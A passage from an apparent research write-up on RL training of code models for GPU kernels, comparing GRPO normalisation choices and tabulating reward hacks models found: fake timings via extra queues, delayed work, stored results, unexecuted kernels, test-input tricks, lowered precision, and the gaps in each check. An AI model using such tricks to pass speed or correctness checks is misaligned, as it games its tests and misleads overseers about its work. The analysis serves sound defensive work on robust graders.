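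The practical benefit is less certain. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compares several versions on school mathematics problems, using a model with about 1 billion parameters. After 80 steps, Dr. GRPO solved 52.9% and 54.4% of the problems in two runs, while standard GRPO solved 52.6%. That gap is no larger than the difference between repeated runs. The Alibaba team's comparison of GRPO with RLOO, which also omits the division, is more relevant because the training rewarded speed. RLOO did better, though only slightly when the starting model was already accurate.

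#### The division also restrains large fakes

Speed rewards give a good reason to be careful about removing the division. The next table shows the advantages of the fake program and the expert-level program from the original group of eight, with and without the division.

| Reward | Fake, with division | Expert level, with division | Fake, without | Expert level, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLPF | +1.49 | +1.49 | +0.76 | +0.76 |
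| Kevin | +2.63 | −0.15 | +42.5 | −2.5 |
| CUDA-L1 | +2.63 | −0.16 | +42.4 | −2.6 |
| Dr. Kernel | +1.21 | +1.21 | +1.81 | +1.81 |

The division keeps every advantage in a group of eight below about 2.65, however extreme the reward. Without it, the fake would get +42.5 under Kevin's reward, while the expert-level program would get +3.8 in another group where the harness detected the same fake. Since one update combines groups from several tasks, one false timing would count about 11 times as much as an excellent program from another group. Kevin's limit on the size of each update would not solve this, because it shrinks every program's contribution by the same factor.

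An uncapped speedup reward therefore needs the division as a crude safety limit, even though the division magnifies noise and small rewards. TritonRL and Dr. Kernel cap the reward, which makes the division unnecessary, and keep the advantages at their original scale. This looks like the better design for a speed reward, though the undetected fake still receives as much reward as the best genuine program.

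Another option is to reduce the effect of doubtful rewards on the group's average and on the update. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) does this by scoring each rollout in two ways and using the pair of scores to estimate how reliable the reward is. A speed harness could do something similar with two timers. The CUDA-L1 programs that moved work to an extra queue would look fast on the GPU's own timer but slow on an ordinary clock that stopped only when the whole GPU had finished. If both timers had the same flaw, the two scores would agree and the method would not help.

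### Which checks catch which hacks

Changing the reward formula can reduce the effect of a fake, but only a check can identify it, and some checks cover less than they seem to. After users on GitHub found that CUDA-L1's programs could delay their work until the correctness test, Li and colleagues added five conditions for the output. It must be a tensor (PyTorch's array type), have an approved type name, be on the right device, have allocated memory and point to a valid address. The second condition compares only the type's name, so a custom type called "Tensor" that reserved some memory could meet all five and still compute its values later.

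The correctness test also misses some cases. Stored results should normally fail it, but a few of CUDA-L1's passed because they happened to be within its tolerance.

The table lists the main hacks from the systems and audits covered so far. The last column is inferred from how each check works, so most of its entries are possible gaps rather than observed failures.

| Hack | Where it appeared | Check or response | What it can miss |
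|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the PyTorch program or falling back on it | Kevin | Search for banned words and operators | Library routines called under other names |
| Writing a kernel but never running it | AutoTriton, Dr. Kernel | Recorder of kernel launches | A kernel that runs but does nothing useful |
| Skipping the work in training mode | Dr. Kernel | Runs in both training and evaluation modes | A program that launches a kernel in only one mode, if one is enough to pass |
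| Moving work to an extra queue | CUDA-L1 | Timer that waits for the program's other queues | Queues that the harness does not track |
| Delaying work until after the timer stops | CUDA-L1 | Five conditions for the output | A custom type with an approved name and reserved memory |
| Reusing stored results or shrinking the task | CUDA-L1 | Prompt rule and checking model | Fakes too modest to trigger a review |
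| Returning a correct answer left in memory | KernelBench's original harness | Running the generated kernel before PyTorch | An answer left by an earlier run on the same input |
| Relying on the test's input values | GPT-5.5's fake ReLU | Larger, smaller and sign-flipped inputs | Properties that all the altered inputs share |
| Lowering the numerical precision | CuTeGen | Manual audit | Most programs in a training run, because there are too many to read |
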